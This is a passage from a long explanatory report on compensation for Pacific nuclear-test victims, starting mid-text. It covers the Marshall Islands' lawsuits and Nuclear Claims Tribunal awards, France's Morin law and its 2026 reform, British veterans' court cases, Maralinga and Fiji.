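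A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2017. It found that Article VI was not "self-executing", meaning that American judges could not enforce it unless Congress passed a law to put it into effect. The treaty could still bind the United States internationally. The court also agreed that the claim was a political question, since judges would have to supervise the president's diplomacy and decide what counted as good faith in nuclear negotiations. A letter to Washington would not have solved either problem.

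### What to write, to whom and when

A small state that wants to bring a similar claim to the International Court should start with the other country's declaration. It needs to know which disputes the declaration excludes, how long it must itself have accepted jurisdiction, and whether it must give notice. It should then send a separate diplomatic note to each government it may sue, through that country's embassy or UN mission. The note should:

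- cite the treaty article, and state any customary rule separately, since Belgium lost the claims it had not raised;
- list the acts or omissions that break the rule, with dates;
- say plainly that they are a breach, instead of urging the government to do more;
- ask for a particular remedy and a reply by a fixed date.

In early 2014 the Marshall Islands could have written to the Foreign Office to say that Britain was breaching Article VI and the matching customary duty. As evidence, it could have cited Britain's votes against negotiations, its refusal to attend the working group and its plans to renew its nuclear weapons. It could then have asked Britain to join talks on a convention by a certain date. If it had also repeated the accusation in a public meeting with British officials present, Britain would have found it even harder to claim it was unaware of the accusation.

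A state should probably allow at least a month between the note and the application to be safe, and Britain and Canada now require six months. The wait is risky because Britain can change its declaration with immediate effect, and could use those six months to exclude the claim. Tomka mentioned this danger as a reason not to require prior notice.

The Gambia and South Africa largely avoided the problem because the Genocide Convention gives the Court jurisdiction, and a member cannot leave it immediately. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause giving the Court jurisdiction. Even with a perfect letter, the Marshall Islands would still have had to overcome Britain's four other objections. Tomka had already accepted one version of the argument about nuclear powers absent from the case.

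## American compensation: the Nuclear Claims Tribunal and Congress

The Marshall Islands did not ask for money in its 2014 lawsuits. It had given up its claims for damage from the tests in an agreement it signed with the United States at Majuro on 25 June 1983. The agreement took effect in 1986 with the Compact of Free Association, which gave the country independence and American economic aid but left the United States in charge of its defence. Under the agreement, the United States provided $150 million for a compensation fund, and the Marshall Islands set up the Nuclear Claims Tribunal to judge claims. The Tribunal awarded about $2.4 billion and paid roughly 3 per cent of it before the money ran out.

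### The settlement of 1986

Islanders were already suing when the two governments signed their agreement. In the early 1980s, 14 groups representing about 5,000 people brought cases in the US Court of Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government. They sought more than $5 billion in damages, according to Pevec (2006) in *The Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal*. Pevec was the lawyer for the people of Enewetak, so he is arguing their side.

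The islanders relied on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. They also argued that by moving people off their land, the United States had made an implied contract to look after them. The government asked the judges to dismiss the cases, but the judges let at least one claim from each of the three groups (Bikini, Enewetak and the atolls downwind) go forward, without yet deciding whether any of these claims was valid.

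The settlement ended the cases. Its main terms appear in the U.S. and Marshall Islands governments' *Implementation of Section 177 of the Compact of Free Association*, usually called the Section 177 Agreement:

- The $150 million fund would provide, "in perpetuity", a way to deal with the consequences of the tests (Article I).
- The agreement was the "full settlement of all claims, past, present and future" against the United States (Article X).
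- No American court could hear such claims, and the courts had to dismiss those already before them (Article XII).
- If islanders sued anyway, the Marshall Islands would cover the American government's losses up to $150 million, the whole value of the fund (Article XI).
- If serious new damage came to light, the Marshall Islands could ask Congress for more money (Article IX).

When a government takes over its citizens' claims against another state, lawyers call it espousal. The government can then settle the claims permanently, whether or not each citizen agrees. Japan did much the same for its fishing industry in 1955.

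The islanders argued that the Marshall Islands could not espouse their claims. Under a traditional rule, a state may espouse a claim only if the victim was its national at the time of the injury, and in 1954 there was no Marshallese state. The Congressional Research Service's 2005 report, *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*, explains that the rule exists to stop people from changing nationality to find a more powerful sponsor. The Marshallese had not done that, which weakens the objection. A stronger objection is that the United States was still their trustee when it negotiated a release from their claims, and it held the classified records of what it had done. In private law, courts are suspicious when a trustee obtains such a release without telling the beneficiary everything.

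The Court of Claims dismissed the cases in 1987 without settling the nationality question. Under earlier Supreme Court decisions, Congress could close the courts to these claims if it provided another adequate way to get compensation. The judges thought it too early to tell whether the Tribunal was adequate, and said that its procedure "cannot be challenged judicially until it has run its course". An appeals court agreed in 1988. The Bikinians had also appealed, but dropped their case in return for $90 million from the United States.

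### Claims for illness

The Tribunal began its personal injury programme in August 1991. The Marshall Islands Revised Code's *Nuclear Claims Tribunal* (2014) provides for a Public Advocate, who helps claimants, and a Defender of the Fund, who can contest their claims. The United States was not a party to the proceedings.

Under a presumption of causation, the Tribunal treated an illness as the result of the tests if the claimant showed that it was on the Tribunal's list and that they had lived anywhere in the Marshall Islands between 1 July 1946 and 19 August 1958. Claimants did not need to know their radiation dose. The list began with 25 conditions and had grown to 35 by 2005.

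The Tribunal modeled its compensation on the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA), which Congress had passed in 1990 for Americans, including people who lived downwind of the Nevada test site. RECA paid every downwinder the same amount, while the Tribunal's awards depended on the illness.

| Illness | RECA payment to downwinders in 2005 | Tribunal award |
|---|---|---|
| Most leukaemias | $50,000 | $125,000 |
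| Breast cancer | $50,000 | $75,000 or $100,000 |
| Thyroid cancer | $50,000 | $50,000 or $75,000 |
| Lung cancer | $50,000 | $37,500 |
| Non-malignant thyroid nodules | Nothing | $12,500 to $50,000 |

Under the presumption, claimants did not have to prove that the tests had caused their own illnesses. The woman exposed on Majuro at age 12 would fail a "more likely than not" test, but the Tribunal would have awarded her at least $50,000.

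The presumption also meant paying many people whom the tests had not made ill. The National Cancer Institute projected in 2010 that fallout caused only about one in 60 cancers in the exposed population. American officials complained that the Tribunal was too generous, because it compensated people for conditions that American programmes did not recognise and gave half-awards to the children of women who had been in the islands during the tests. These criticisms of the details are fair, but RECA uses a presumption too. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the only way to be sure of compensating the real victims was to pay everyone with a listed cancer.

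By the end of 2004 the Tribunal had awarded $87.4 million to 1,917 people and paid $71.7 million of it. It paid in instalments because it was short of money, and more than 40 per cent of the recipients died before receiving the full amount.

### The price of Enewetak

Land claims were far larger. In 1947 the American military governor told the people of Enewetak that they would probably be away for three to five years. They spent 33 years on Ujelang, where they often went hungry. After the nuclear tests, as Pevec recounts, the United States used their atoll as a target for long-range missiles and tested rocket motors there. A clean-up from 1977 to 1980 allowed the people to return, but more than half of the land was still contaminated.

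The Tribunal awarded them money for the use of their land, the cost of restoring it and the hardship of exile.

To value the lost use, appraisers estimated what the United States should have paid in rent. For each year from 1947 they calculated

loss = (rent per acre × acres unavailable) − value of living on Ujelang − compensation already paid

and added interest up to 1996. They counted the whole atoll, which they put at 1,953 acres, until the people returned in October 1980, and 1,306 acres after that.

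The appraisers also valued the use of the land for the 30 years from May 1996. The Tribunal expected the land to be clean by the end of that period. At $4,105 an acre, 1,306 acres would bring in about $5.4 million a year. At 8 per cent interest, 30 such payments would be worth about $60 million in May 1996. The Tribunal adjusted the appraisers' estimates and awarded $50.2 million.

The cost of restoration depended on how clean the land had to be. In 1998 the Tribunal chose a limit of 0.15 mSv a year above natural background. It took this limit from US Environmental Protection Agency guidance for domestic contaminated sites, reasoning that the Marshallese deserved the same protection as Americans. Consultants compared 30 options and recommended removing some soil and treating the rest with potassium, which reduces the radioactive caesium that crops absorb. This would cost about $100 million.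 The Tribunal deducted $10 million for earlier American payments and later added $16 million for replanting, which it had left out by mistake.

For hardship, it allowed $4,500 for each person for each of the 16 worst years on Ujelang and $3,000 for each of the other 17. Someone who was there throughout would therefore receive

(16 × $4,500) + (17 × $3,000) = $123,000

The Tribunal refused to add the cost of new housing, saying the people could pay for it out of the money for lost use.

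| Part of the Enewetak award | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost use of land, 1947–1996 | 149 |
| Lost use of land, 1996–2026 | 50 |
| Restoration of land | 108 |
| Hardship on Ujelang | 34 |
| Interest up to the date of the award | 45 |
| Total | 386 |

Rent and the interest on it make up nearly two-thirds of the total and are also its most doubtful part. The Congressional Research Service thought the method was sound but the figures too high. The appraisers took their rents from leases on two distant atolls, where the Marshallese government had set an official rate of $2,500 an acre in 1979 and $3,000 in 1989. Average rents in the 1970s had been under $600. The appraisers also assumed that landowners would have saved every dollar of rent and invested it in US government bonds. They charged rent up to 2026 for 182 acres that the explosions had destroyed, when it would have made more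 sense to pay for that land once.

The clean-up standard is easier to defend, though the argument for it has a weakness. The US Department of Energy, which would probably be responsible if Enewetak were American territory, generally uses a limit of 1 mSv. It has agreed to 0.15 mSv at two former weapons plants, Hanford and Rocky Flats, but nobody plans to live or farm there, so workers can leave more contamination in the soil and still meet the limit. American officials also said that tests on people living in the islands showed doses already below 0.15 mSv. Those results are reassuring about the inhabited islands, but they are little evidence of the doses people would receive on islands they avoid because of contamination.

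These objections are more about how much is owed than whether anything is owed. Cutting the rent and interest by half would still leave an award of $264 million. The people of Enewetak had received $1.7 million, or 0.4 per cent of the full award.

### What the Tribunal awarded and paid

The Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal awarded the people of Bikini $563.3 million in March 2001. In December 2006 it awarded the people of Utrik more than $307 million. By then the fund was almost empty, and RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the people of Utrik would receive nothing unless the United States provided more money. In 2007 the Tribunal awarded Rongelap about $1 billion.

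*Revisiting the Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal* (Briscoe, 2025) gives final totals of over $91 million for personal injuries and $2.3 billion for property. The payments below come from a 2005 Congressional Research Service list. Only about $4 million was left in the fund at that time, so later payments cannot have added much.

| Type of claim | Awarded | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
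| Personal injury | $91 million | $71.7 million | 79% |
| Property, including hardship | $2,300 million | $3.9 million | 0.17% |
| Total | $2,391 million | $75.6 million | 3.2% |

The property figure slightly understates the share of compensation that the United States paid. The four atolls also received $183.75 million directly from the fund, and the Tribunal deducted earlier compensation before making its awards. Adding that sum to both the awards and the payments raises the share paid for property to about 8 per cent.

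### Why the fund ran out

The two governments expected the fund to earn at least $18 million a year, or 12 per cent of $150 million. Over 15 years that would come to $270 million, and they had committed all of it:

- $183.75 million to the people of Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utrik;
- $45.75 million for the Tribunal's awards and $7.5 million for its running costs;
- $33 million for health care and radiation monitoring.

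If the fund earned less, its managers still had to make these payments and take the difference out of the original $150 million. The fund lost 15 per cent of its value in 1987, soon after it started. By 2001 it had earned about $160 million, $110 million less than planned, which left only about $40 million of capital. The Tribunal drew on this to pay injury awards, and investments fell again in 2001 and 2002. By 2009, after 23 years, the fund was empty.

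The fund ran out because of poor returns, but most of the unpaid awards would have remained unpaid even if returns had been good. From 2001, the agreement set aside at least three-quarters of the fund's annual earnings for awards. If the fund had kept its capital and earned 12 per cent every year, that minimum share would have been $13.5 million a year. Paying $2.3 billion at that rate would take 170 years, even without interest. The governments had fixed the size of the fund before anyone had valued the land.

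The health programme had a similar problem. It was meant for the people of the four atolls but ended up with nearly 13,500 people enrolled and a budget of $2 million a year, or about $150 per person.

### The petition of 2000

In September 2000 the Marshall Islands asked Congress for more money under Article IX, the "changed circumstances" clause. The clause applies only if the damage arose or came to light after the agreement took effect, could not reasonably have been identified by then, and makes the settlement "manifestly inadequate". Congress does not have to pay even if a request meets all three conditions.

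As updated for later awards, the petition sought about $3.3 billion:

- $15.7 million for unpaid injury awards;
- $949 million for the land awards to Enewetak and Bikini;
- $50 million for clinics and other medical facilities;
- $45 million a year for 50 years, or $2.25 billion, for health care.

The Marshallese government argued that the facts had changed since 1986. In the early 1990s the United States had declassified the yields of the tests other than Bravo, which suggested that fallout had reached many more atolls than the four in the settlement. Scientists had raised their estimates of the harm from radiation, and safety limits had become stricter. The fund had also earned much less than both governments had expected.

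The State, Energy and Defense departments replied in November 2004 that none of this qualified. They argued that the clause did not cover bad investment results or high medical costs, and that the parties could have identified any property damage in 1986. They also maintained that dangerous fallout had been limited to the northern atolls.

The American reply is strongest on the land claims. The people of Enewetak had been suing over the damage to their atoll since 1982, so it is hard to say that nobody knew about it in 1986. The stricter clean-up standard is a better argument for the claimants, since it meant that land both governments had considered safe might not be. But it is not obvious that a new safety limit counts as newly discovered damage.

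The reply is weaker on illness, because later dose estimates, which the Marshallese negotiators did not have, confirmed that tests other than Bravo mattered. But this argument best supports the $15.7 million in unpaid injury awards and part of the health programme, and offers little support for the $949 million in land awards.

Officials in Washington had also doubted that the Tribunal was independent. In 2002 the Marshall Islands commissioned Richard Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, to examine the Tribunal. He found that its procedures closely resembled those of American courts and that it was reasonably independent of the Marshallese parliament. Congressional committees held hearings on the petition in May and July 2005, but Congress never paid the awards.

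### The suits of 2006

The people of Bikini and Enewetak went back to the American courts in April 2006. They argued that the Tribunal process was complete, as the judges of 1987 had required, and that the Tribunal had paid them less than 1 per cent of what it had awarded them. The Court of Federal Claims, which had replaced the Court of Claims, dismissed the suits in 2007. An appeals court upheld the decision in January 2009, ruling that the settlement had removed such claims from the courts. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in April 2010.

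The wording of Article XII supports this result, since it denies jurisdiction to every American court and makes no exception for a fund that runs out of money. But in 1988 judges had dismissed the earlier suits partly because they could not yet tell whether the compensation would be adequate. When the islanders returned with evidence that it was not, no court would consider it, and the 2009 decision left unresolved the constitutional question of whether they had received just compensation.

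### The Bikini resettlement fund

The people of Bikini also had a $110 million trust fund from Congress for their resettlement. It consisted of $20 million provided in 1982 and the $90 million they received for dropping their appeal. The US Department of the Interior had to approve how they spent the money.

In 2017, when the fund held about $59 million, the local council asked to manage the money itself, and the department gave up control. The council bought land in Hawaii, ships and an aircraft, among other things, and by early 2023 almost nothing was left. Many Bikinians lost payments they depended on. The headline of PINA's *Trump-era officials under fire as nuclear fund for Bikini islanders is squandered* (2023) puts much of the blame on Washington.

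The council and the department both bear some responsibility. The council reasonably objected to a foreign department deciding how its people could use their own compensation, and it had spent decades asking for permission. But the fund was also for Bikinians who were too young to vote or not yet born, and the department ended its supervision without putting another safeguard in place. A trust with independent managers and a yearly limit on withdrawals would have protected them without leaving the decisions to Washington. The Section 177 Agreement set up a separate trust for Bikini along these lines. The people could withdraw at most 3 per cent of its capital, only in an emergency and no more than once every three years.

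### The American case

American governments of both parties have held since 1986 that the United States owes nothing more, and they have a serious argument. An elected Marshallese government signed the agreement, voters approved the Compact in a plebiscite, and the United States paid the $150 million in full. The islanders gave up lawsuits they might have lost. If a government could reopen a settlement whenever the costs turned out higher than expected, other governments would have less reason to settle.

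The United States has also spent a good deal outside the Tribunal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freely Associated States and Issues for Congress* (2024) puts total spending at $531 million by 2004 and roughly $600 million by 2019, including the $150 million fund. The rest went on clean-up, resettlement, food, medical care and direct payments. About half of the $531 million was *ex gratia*.

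Marshallese officials reply that much of this money paid for American research on radiation and did not directly help the communities. They are partly right, since the 2004 total includes about $138 million for the Department of Energy's medical and monitoring programmes, which combined treatment with research. Even so, $600 million is eight times what the Tribunal paid, so the Tribunal's figures alone omit most of the American contribution.

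The weakest part of the American case is the claim that the settlement was morally as well as legally final. In the Compact, the United States accepted responsibility for compensation and agreed to a tribunal that would make a "final determination" of claims. It then declined to fund most of what the tribunal awarded. The agreement did not require it to pay the rest, but the Marshallese could reasonably have expected a tribunal set up to value their claims to have some influence on what they received.

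### The trust fund money of 2024

The Compact's economic terms come up for renewal about every 20 years, which gives the Marshall Islands a chance to raise the subject of the tests again. Phillip Muller, the country's chief negotiator, told Civil Beat (2023), a Hawaii news site, that the United States "wrongfully and mistakenly refused" to discuss the tests in the 2003 renewal. Twenty years later the Marshall Islands had more leverage, because the United States was worried about China's influence in the Pacific and wanted to keep its missile range at Kwajalein.

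The two governments signed new agreements in October 2023, and President Biden signed the law approving them in March 2024. Congress's researchers put the package for the Marshall Islands at about $2.3 billion over 20 years. It includes $700 million for a trust fund, to be paid as $200 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026 and $100 million in 2027, according to the memorandum on the website of the Habele Institute, a non-profit group that works in Micronesia. The memorandum also provides $10 million to make documents about the tests easier to obtain and $5 million for a museum and research centre.

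The governments describe the $700 million differently. Muller said they had "repurposed" the trust fund for people who had suffered from American nuclear or other military activities. According to a resolution in the Marshallese parliament, one purpose was to meet the "unmet needs" of people affected by the tests. But PINA reported in 2024 that the trust fund agreement does not contain the word "nuclear" because the State Department refused to allow it. Taylor Ruggles, a senior adviser at the department, said the new Compact responded to Marshallese priorities while respecting the "full and final settlement" of 1986.

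The ambiguity helped both sides sign, because the Marshallese government could tell voters it had won money for victims and the State Department could deny it had reopened the settlement. Describing his bargaining position to RNZ (2023), Muller recalled friends in Congress urging him to "take what you have".

Victims stand to gain less than the full $700 million from this arrangement. The money does not go to the Tribunal, and nobody with an unpaid award has a right to any of it. A committee with members from both governments oversees the fund, so American officials have a say in how much goes to people affected by the tests. The Marshallese parliament also wants to use the new Compact money for regular payments to everyone living in the country, and some of the trust fund is for Kwajalein. Even the full $700 million would cover only about a third of the unpaid awards. The U.S. Department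 of the Interior has announced the first $200 million.

### Where the claims stand in 2026

The Marshall Islands puts the unpaid awards at more than $2.2 billion. Its National Nuclear Commission, the government body responsible for the nuclear legacy, lists full payment of all past and future awards as the first aim of its strategy. The UN human rights office also called for reparations in October 2026. The American courts are closed to these claims, and only Congress can provide the money, though it has no legal duty to do so. The Tribunal awarded Enewetak future rent for a period that ended in May 2026, and the money meant to make the land usable by then is still unpaid.

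In 2025 Congress extended RECA to more Americans, and by November 2026 the government had approved over 14,000 new claims worth more than $1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion*. That is about 11 times what the Tribunal ever awarded for illness. The Marshallese government was "astounded" when an earlier plan to expand American compensation left its people out, according to PINA's *Marshalls ‘astounded’ at exclusion from U.S nuclear compensation plan* (2023). The 2025 law left them out too, although American servicemen who took part in the tests at Bikini and Enewetak can claim under RECA.

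## French and British responses to claims

France also compensates people by statute. Under the original 2010 version, the state accepted fewer than 3 per cent of claims. Parliament changed one clause on 1 December 2026, and the state then accepted 44 per cent. Britain has never passed a comparable law for the people of Kiritimati or for its own servicemen.

### France before 2010

For decades, French governments maintained that the tests had been clean. A sick soldier could apply to a military pensions tribunal, but had to show that his service had caused the illness. Islanders who had never worked for the test centre had almost no way to make a claim. Veterans in France and former test workers in Polynesia each formed an association in 2001, and their court cases accumulated. A witness later told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that the defence minister, Hervé Morin, wanted a presumption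 of causation partly to end these cases.

In January 2010 the French parliament passed what became known as the Morin law. A claimant had to have been in a listed place at a listed time and to have an illness on an official list, which began with 18 conditions and now has 23. At first the law covered only parts of French Polynesia, but in 2013 parliament extended it to anyone who had been anywhere in the territory between July 1966 and the end of 1998.

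### The "negligible risk" exception

A claimant who met these conditions benefited from the presumption unless the risk from the tests could be considered "negligible". The compensation committee, CIVEN, generally applied this exception when it calculated a probability of causation below 1 per cent. That sounds generous next to a "more likely than not" rule. But the official doses were so low that hardly anyone could pass it. Each gray adds very roughly half the normal risk of a solid cancer, so a 1 per cent probability requires about

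0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 Gy, or 20 mSv

The required dose varies considerably with the type of cancer and the person's age, but the highest official dose for a small child in the Gambier Islands after Aldebaran was only 9.4 mSv.

Buffet's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (2026), a report for the French Senate, records 31 acceptances among 1,216 claims from 2010 to 2017, or about 2.5 per cent. The state committed 1.1 million euros in the first four years. *Malades des essais nucléaires* (2026), published in Le Courrier de France, a newspaper produced entirely by AI, puts the acceptance rate for the same period at about 7 per cent, so the two figures must rest on different counts. At either rate, the exception had largely cancelled the presumption.

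### The threshold of one millisievert

In February 2017 parliament deleted the exception. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, advised that CIVEN could now refuse an eligible claimant only by showing that the cancer was caused entirely by something else. Nobody can show that for most cancers. Five of CIVEN's eight members resigned in protest.

In May 2018 the reconstituted committee decided to refuse anyone whose dose from the tests had stayed below 1 mSv in every year. The law did not yet provide for this threshold, but parliament wrote it into the budget law for 2019. In 2020 parliament also applied the threshold to claims filed before that law, but the Constitutional Council struck down the retroactive rule in 2021.

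| Rule in force | Period | Claims or decisions | Accepted | Not accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible risk | 2010–2017 | 1,216 | 31 | 1,185 | 2.5% |
| 1 mSv threshold (from May 2018) | 2018–2024 | 2,138 | 945 | 1,193 | 44.2% |
| 1 mSv threshold, one year | 2023 | 287 | 137 | 150 | 48% |
| 1 mSv threshold, one year | 2024 | 575 | 169 | 406 | 29% |

We have no useful figure for the months when the law contained neither the exception nor the threshold, so the comparison is between two dose tests, one of roughly 20 mSv and one of 1 mSv. The change of test best explains the jump, because the conditions on place and time stayed the same and the list of illnesses grew only slightly.

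The later fall in the rate has more to do with who was applying. CIVEN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025) counts 815 new claims in 2024, two and a half times as many as in 2022. Le Courrier de France reports that the increase followed an offer of help with paperwork in Polynesia. The offer brought in more residents, whose official doses were often low, and more people who did not meet the basic conditions. CIVEN reports 406 refusals in 2024, 243 because of the threshold and 163 because the illness, place or date was not covered. For 2023, it reports 104 and 46 respectively.

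Residents were more likely than workers and servicemen to fail the threshold. By Le Courrier de France's count, CIVEN accepted 155 claims in 2025 from residents who had never worked at the test sites and refused 244 because of their dose. It accepted 75 claims from workers and servicemen and refused 34. CIVEN accepted 39 per cent of eligible residents' claims, compared with 69 per cent of those from eligible workers and servicemen.

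By the end of 2025 the state had paid 107.6 million euros on 1,538 claims, an average of about 70,000 euros each. The annual acceptances in the table, plus the 230 in 2025, add up to only 1,206, and Buffet does not explain the other 332. Some may come from claimants who won in court after CIVEN refused them.

### The inquiry of 2025

The Assemblée nationale's inquiry reported on 10 June 2025. Its chair, Didier Le Gac, from the governing camp, and its rapporteur, Mereana Reid Arbelot, a left-wing deputy from French Polynesia, concluded that both the negligible-risk exception and the threshold had served to limit spending and had unjustly excluded victims. They wanted the state to pay because it was responsible for the harm, whereas the Morin law treated compensation as national solidarity.

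Much of the evidence concerned the 1 mSv threshold. Radiation experts have found no dose below which the risk of cancer is zero, and Dominique Laurier, whose evidence a deputy quoted at an Assemblée nationale hearing, said that science could not demonstrate such a dose. The 1 mSv limit is a rule for managing present-day exposure and was not designed to determine, fifty years later, why a person fell ill.

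An expert from the nuclear safety authority also told the inquiry under oath that nobody could prove a particular person had received less than 1 mSv from Centaure. This was the most damaging point because the law put the burden of proof on CIVEN. CIVEN met that burden by looking up the claimant's age, year and place in the CEA's dose tables, which independent researchers had already challenged. It could refuse a claimant whose calculated dose was 0.9 mSv even if the margin of error extended well above 1 mSv.

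The same science also poses a problem for the claimants, because if every dose carries some risk, a very small dose carries a very small risk. On the rough figure used above, only about one cancer in 2,000 among people who received 1 mSv would be due to the radiation. Removing the threshold therefore means paying many people whom the tests did not make ill. The argument for paying them anyway is that the state created the risk and kept the records secret.

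The inquiry also found that the authorities had held stocks of iodine for the population since 1966 but did not hand it out because they feared arousing distrust. Iodine taken in time keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. The commission that was supposed to review the compensation law twice a year did not meet between February 2021 and April 2025.

### What the law of December 2026 changes

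Le Gac and Reid Arbelot turned their findings into a bill in December 2025. Both houses passed it unanimously at first reading, the Assemblée on 29 January 2026 and the Senate, with amendments, on 28 May. The government then changed its mind and, according to Le Courrier de France, wanted the presumption to be open to challenge again and to cover fewer places. *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026), from the French parliament's television channel LCP, reports that the attempt failed on 1 December. The final vote was 203 in favour and none against, with 99 abstentions, according to Lampions' *L'Assemblée a tranché* (2026), which uses the Assemblée's voting data, though some newspapers called it unanimous.

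A French bill normally becomes final only when both houses have passed the same words, so the law is the text that the Senate had approved in May. That text, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître les victimes de l'exposition aux essais* (2026), makes these changes:

- **Dose.** The threshold disappears. Anyone who meets the conditions on illness, place and time benefits from a presumption of exposure that no evidence can rebut.
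- **Refused claims.** People whom CIVEN has turned down can apply again within six years, and CIVEN must answer within six months.
- **Relatives.** Families can claim for their own losses as well as on behalf of someone who has died. If CIVEN has already compensated the victim, they have ten years to do so.
- **Health costs.** The state must repay the health insurance funds, chiefly Polynesia's Caisse de prévoyance sociale, for treating recognised victims. Officials have two years to work out the sum.
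- **Children.** A person whose mother was in French Polynesia while pregnant, between July 1966 and the end of 1974, can claim for a listed illness.

The law also tightens some conditions, as the press reported. Until now, a stay of any length anywhere in the territory up to 1998 was enough to apply. For the years of atmospheric testing, the new law covers the whole territory, but only for people who spent at least six months there. From 1975 to 1998, it covers only Moruroa, Fangataufa and zones where the state has set up health monitoring because of the tests.

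The restriction after 1974 will probably deprive few people of an award, since underground tests gave residents very small doses and CIVEN was already refusing most such claims. About a fifth of the people CIVEN refused in 2025 because their dose was too low were born in 1975 or later.

The six-month rule may do more damage. Buffet justifies it as a way to exclude tourists, but no tourist has ever had a claim examined, and the wording makes no exception for servicemen or workers. A sailor who spent four months at Moruroa during the 1970 tests seems to be excluded, while one who spent a week there in 1975, when the tests were underground, is covered. If parliament did not intend this, it will have to amend the law again.

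Polynesians also gain some control over the scheme. Their president will co-chair the commission that proposes additions to the list of illnesses, and their medical council will nominate a member of CIVEN. But the Senate removed an article they had asked for, which would have brought the scattered archives on the tests under one authority.

In its January advice on the bill, the Conseil d'État warned that an irrebuttable presumption makes the state responsible for every listed cancer among eligible people, although some 41 per cent of cancers are linked to avoidable causes such as tobacco and alcohol. It still thought parliament was entitled to do this, because only the state could have carried out the tests and it had exposed people in identifiable places and years. The Marshall Islands' Nuclear Claims Tribunal had used much the same design. The main difference is that its fund was fixed,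 while French claimants will be able to draw on the national budget.

### The cost, and whether the law is in force

The official estimate is 2.3 billion euros. Nacer (2026), in *Essais nucléaires en Polynésie*, attributes it to the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, and gives the period as ten years. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) gives 10 to 20 years.

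Buffet's estimate allows 70,000 euros for each victim, 35,000 for the victim's relatives and 70,000 for past medical care. The total is 346 million euros for the 1,538 accepted claims and the 1,056 refused ones that might now succeed, leaving out the victim's 70,000 where it has already been paid. New claims would add 105 to 175 million a year. At those rates, spending would reach 2.3 billion after 11 to 19 years, which fits Boursorama's version better than Nacer's.

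The number of claimants is the main uncertainty. Polynesia's health fund has counted up to 15,000 people with a listed illness since 1985. If all of them, or their families, made successful claims, the cost would be

15,000 × (70,000 + 35,000 + 70,000) ≈ 2.6 billion euros

About 1 billion of that would go to the health fund, which is close to the figure LABRATS publishes from the French branch of the anti-nuclear campaign ICAN. Many families will probably never apply, because the patient died long ago or the medical file is lost.

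The law does not yet appear to be in force. The Assemblée nationale's official file, *Reconnaître les victimes de l'exposition aux essais nucléaires français* (2025), recorded the final vote at the start of December 2026 but no promulgation. The president normally has 15 days to promulgate a law, or longer if someone refers it to the Constitutional Council. The six-year period for renewed claims begins only at promulgation.

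### Kiritimati

Britain has no compensation scheme for the islanders who were on Kiritimati during its tests. British governments have maintained that the bombs burst too high to leave significant fallout on the island. Ruff's account of the low burst in April 1958 is a good reason to doubt this. But no one has reconstructed the islanders' doses as American scientists did for the Marshallese, so a sick islander has little evidence to put before a court or a minister.

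Kiritimati did receive a clean-up, mostly of ordinary military waste. British forces left vehicles, fuel drums, asbestos and other rubbish behind when they withdrew in the 1960s, and much of it stayed there until contractors for the Ministry of Defence cleared it in the 2000s. A New Zealand survey in 1981 found little radioactivity in the environment. This is reassuring for current residents, but it is poor evidence about exposure to short-lived iodine-131 in 1958.

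The United States has not set up a scheme for the islanders either, despite its own tests there in 1962.

### British servicemen in court

British test veterans could vote, hire lawyers and lobby their members of parliament, but they still lost almost every important case. Until 1987, the law largely prevented servicemen from suing the government for injuries in service. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against two veterans of Kiritimati, Kenneth McGinley and Edward Egan, who had argued that Britain withheld records they needed for their pension appeals. They lost mainly because they had not used a procedure for requesting the documents.

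The largest suit began in 2004 and eventually had just over 1,000 claimants, including veterans from New Zealand and Fiji. Their new evidence came from New Zealand scientists, who found about three times as much of one kind of chromosome damage in 50 sailors from the Kiritimati tests as in a comparison group. But English law gives injured people three years to sue from when they know that the defendant's actions may have caused their injury. The judges took ten claims as test cases, and in March 2012 the Supreme Court ruled by 4 to 3 that nine of them were too late.

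The majority held that the veterans had "known" enough for the time limit to start once they reasonably believed that radiation had made them ill, which for most was many years before they sued. The minority replied that a belief without scientific support is not knowledge. The veterans could not prove their case without the chromosome study, but by the time it existed, they had held their belief for longer than the time limit allowed. The court could have waived the time limit, but the majority declined, partly because it thought the veterans had almost no chance of proving that radiation had caused their illnesses.

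War pensions were a better route for veterans, because those who apply more than seven years after leaving the forces need only reliable evidence that raises a reasonable doubt about whether service caused the illness. In 1988 Sarah Darby and colleagues compared more than 20,000 test participants with a similar number of other servicemen and found 22 leukaemia deaths among the participants and 6 among the others. Much of the gap arose because the comparison group had unusually few cases, but the finding was enough to create a reasonable doubt, and the government began to award pensions for leukaemia. Veterans with other cancers have usually had to argue their cases individually, and many have failed.

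In 2022 the British government announced a medal for people who had taken part in the tests. Veterans and civilians from Fiji and Kiribati could apply for it too.

### Maralinga and Fiji

Australia did much better than Kiribati. Britain tested atomic bombs at Maralinga, in the South Australian desert, in 1956 and 1957, then scattered plutonium there in smaller trials. In 1968 Australia accepted Britain's clean-up and released it from most further liability. Later surveys found far more plutonium than the Australians had expected, and a royal commission in 1984–85 said that Britain should pay for a proper clean-up. In 1993 Britain agreed to pay £20 million *ex gratia*, which covered somewhat less than half of the clean-up's cost of about A$108 million.

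In return, Australia accepted the money as a final settlement and agreed to protect Britain against further claims from Australians. The Aboriginal owners of the land, the Maralinga Tjarutja, received A$13.5 million from the Australian government. As with Japan's settlement over Castle Bravo, one government paid another and left it to deal with the people who had been harmed.

Fiji got no such payment for the men it had sent to Kiritimati. In January 2015 its prime minister, Frank Bainimarama, announced that Fiji would stop waiting for Britain and pay the men itself. Each veteran, or his family, was to receive F$9,855, then about £3,000. Only 24 of the veterans were still alive. The budget of F$2.95 million was enough for 299 payments, about one for each of the nearly 300 Fijians who served. The sum was small by French standards, but the men did not have to prove a radiation dose or even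 an illness.

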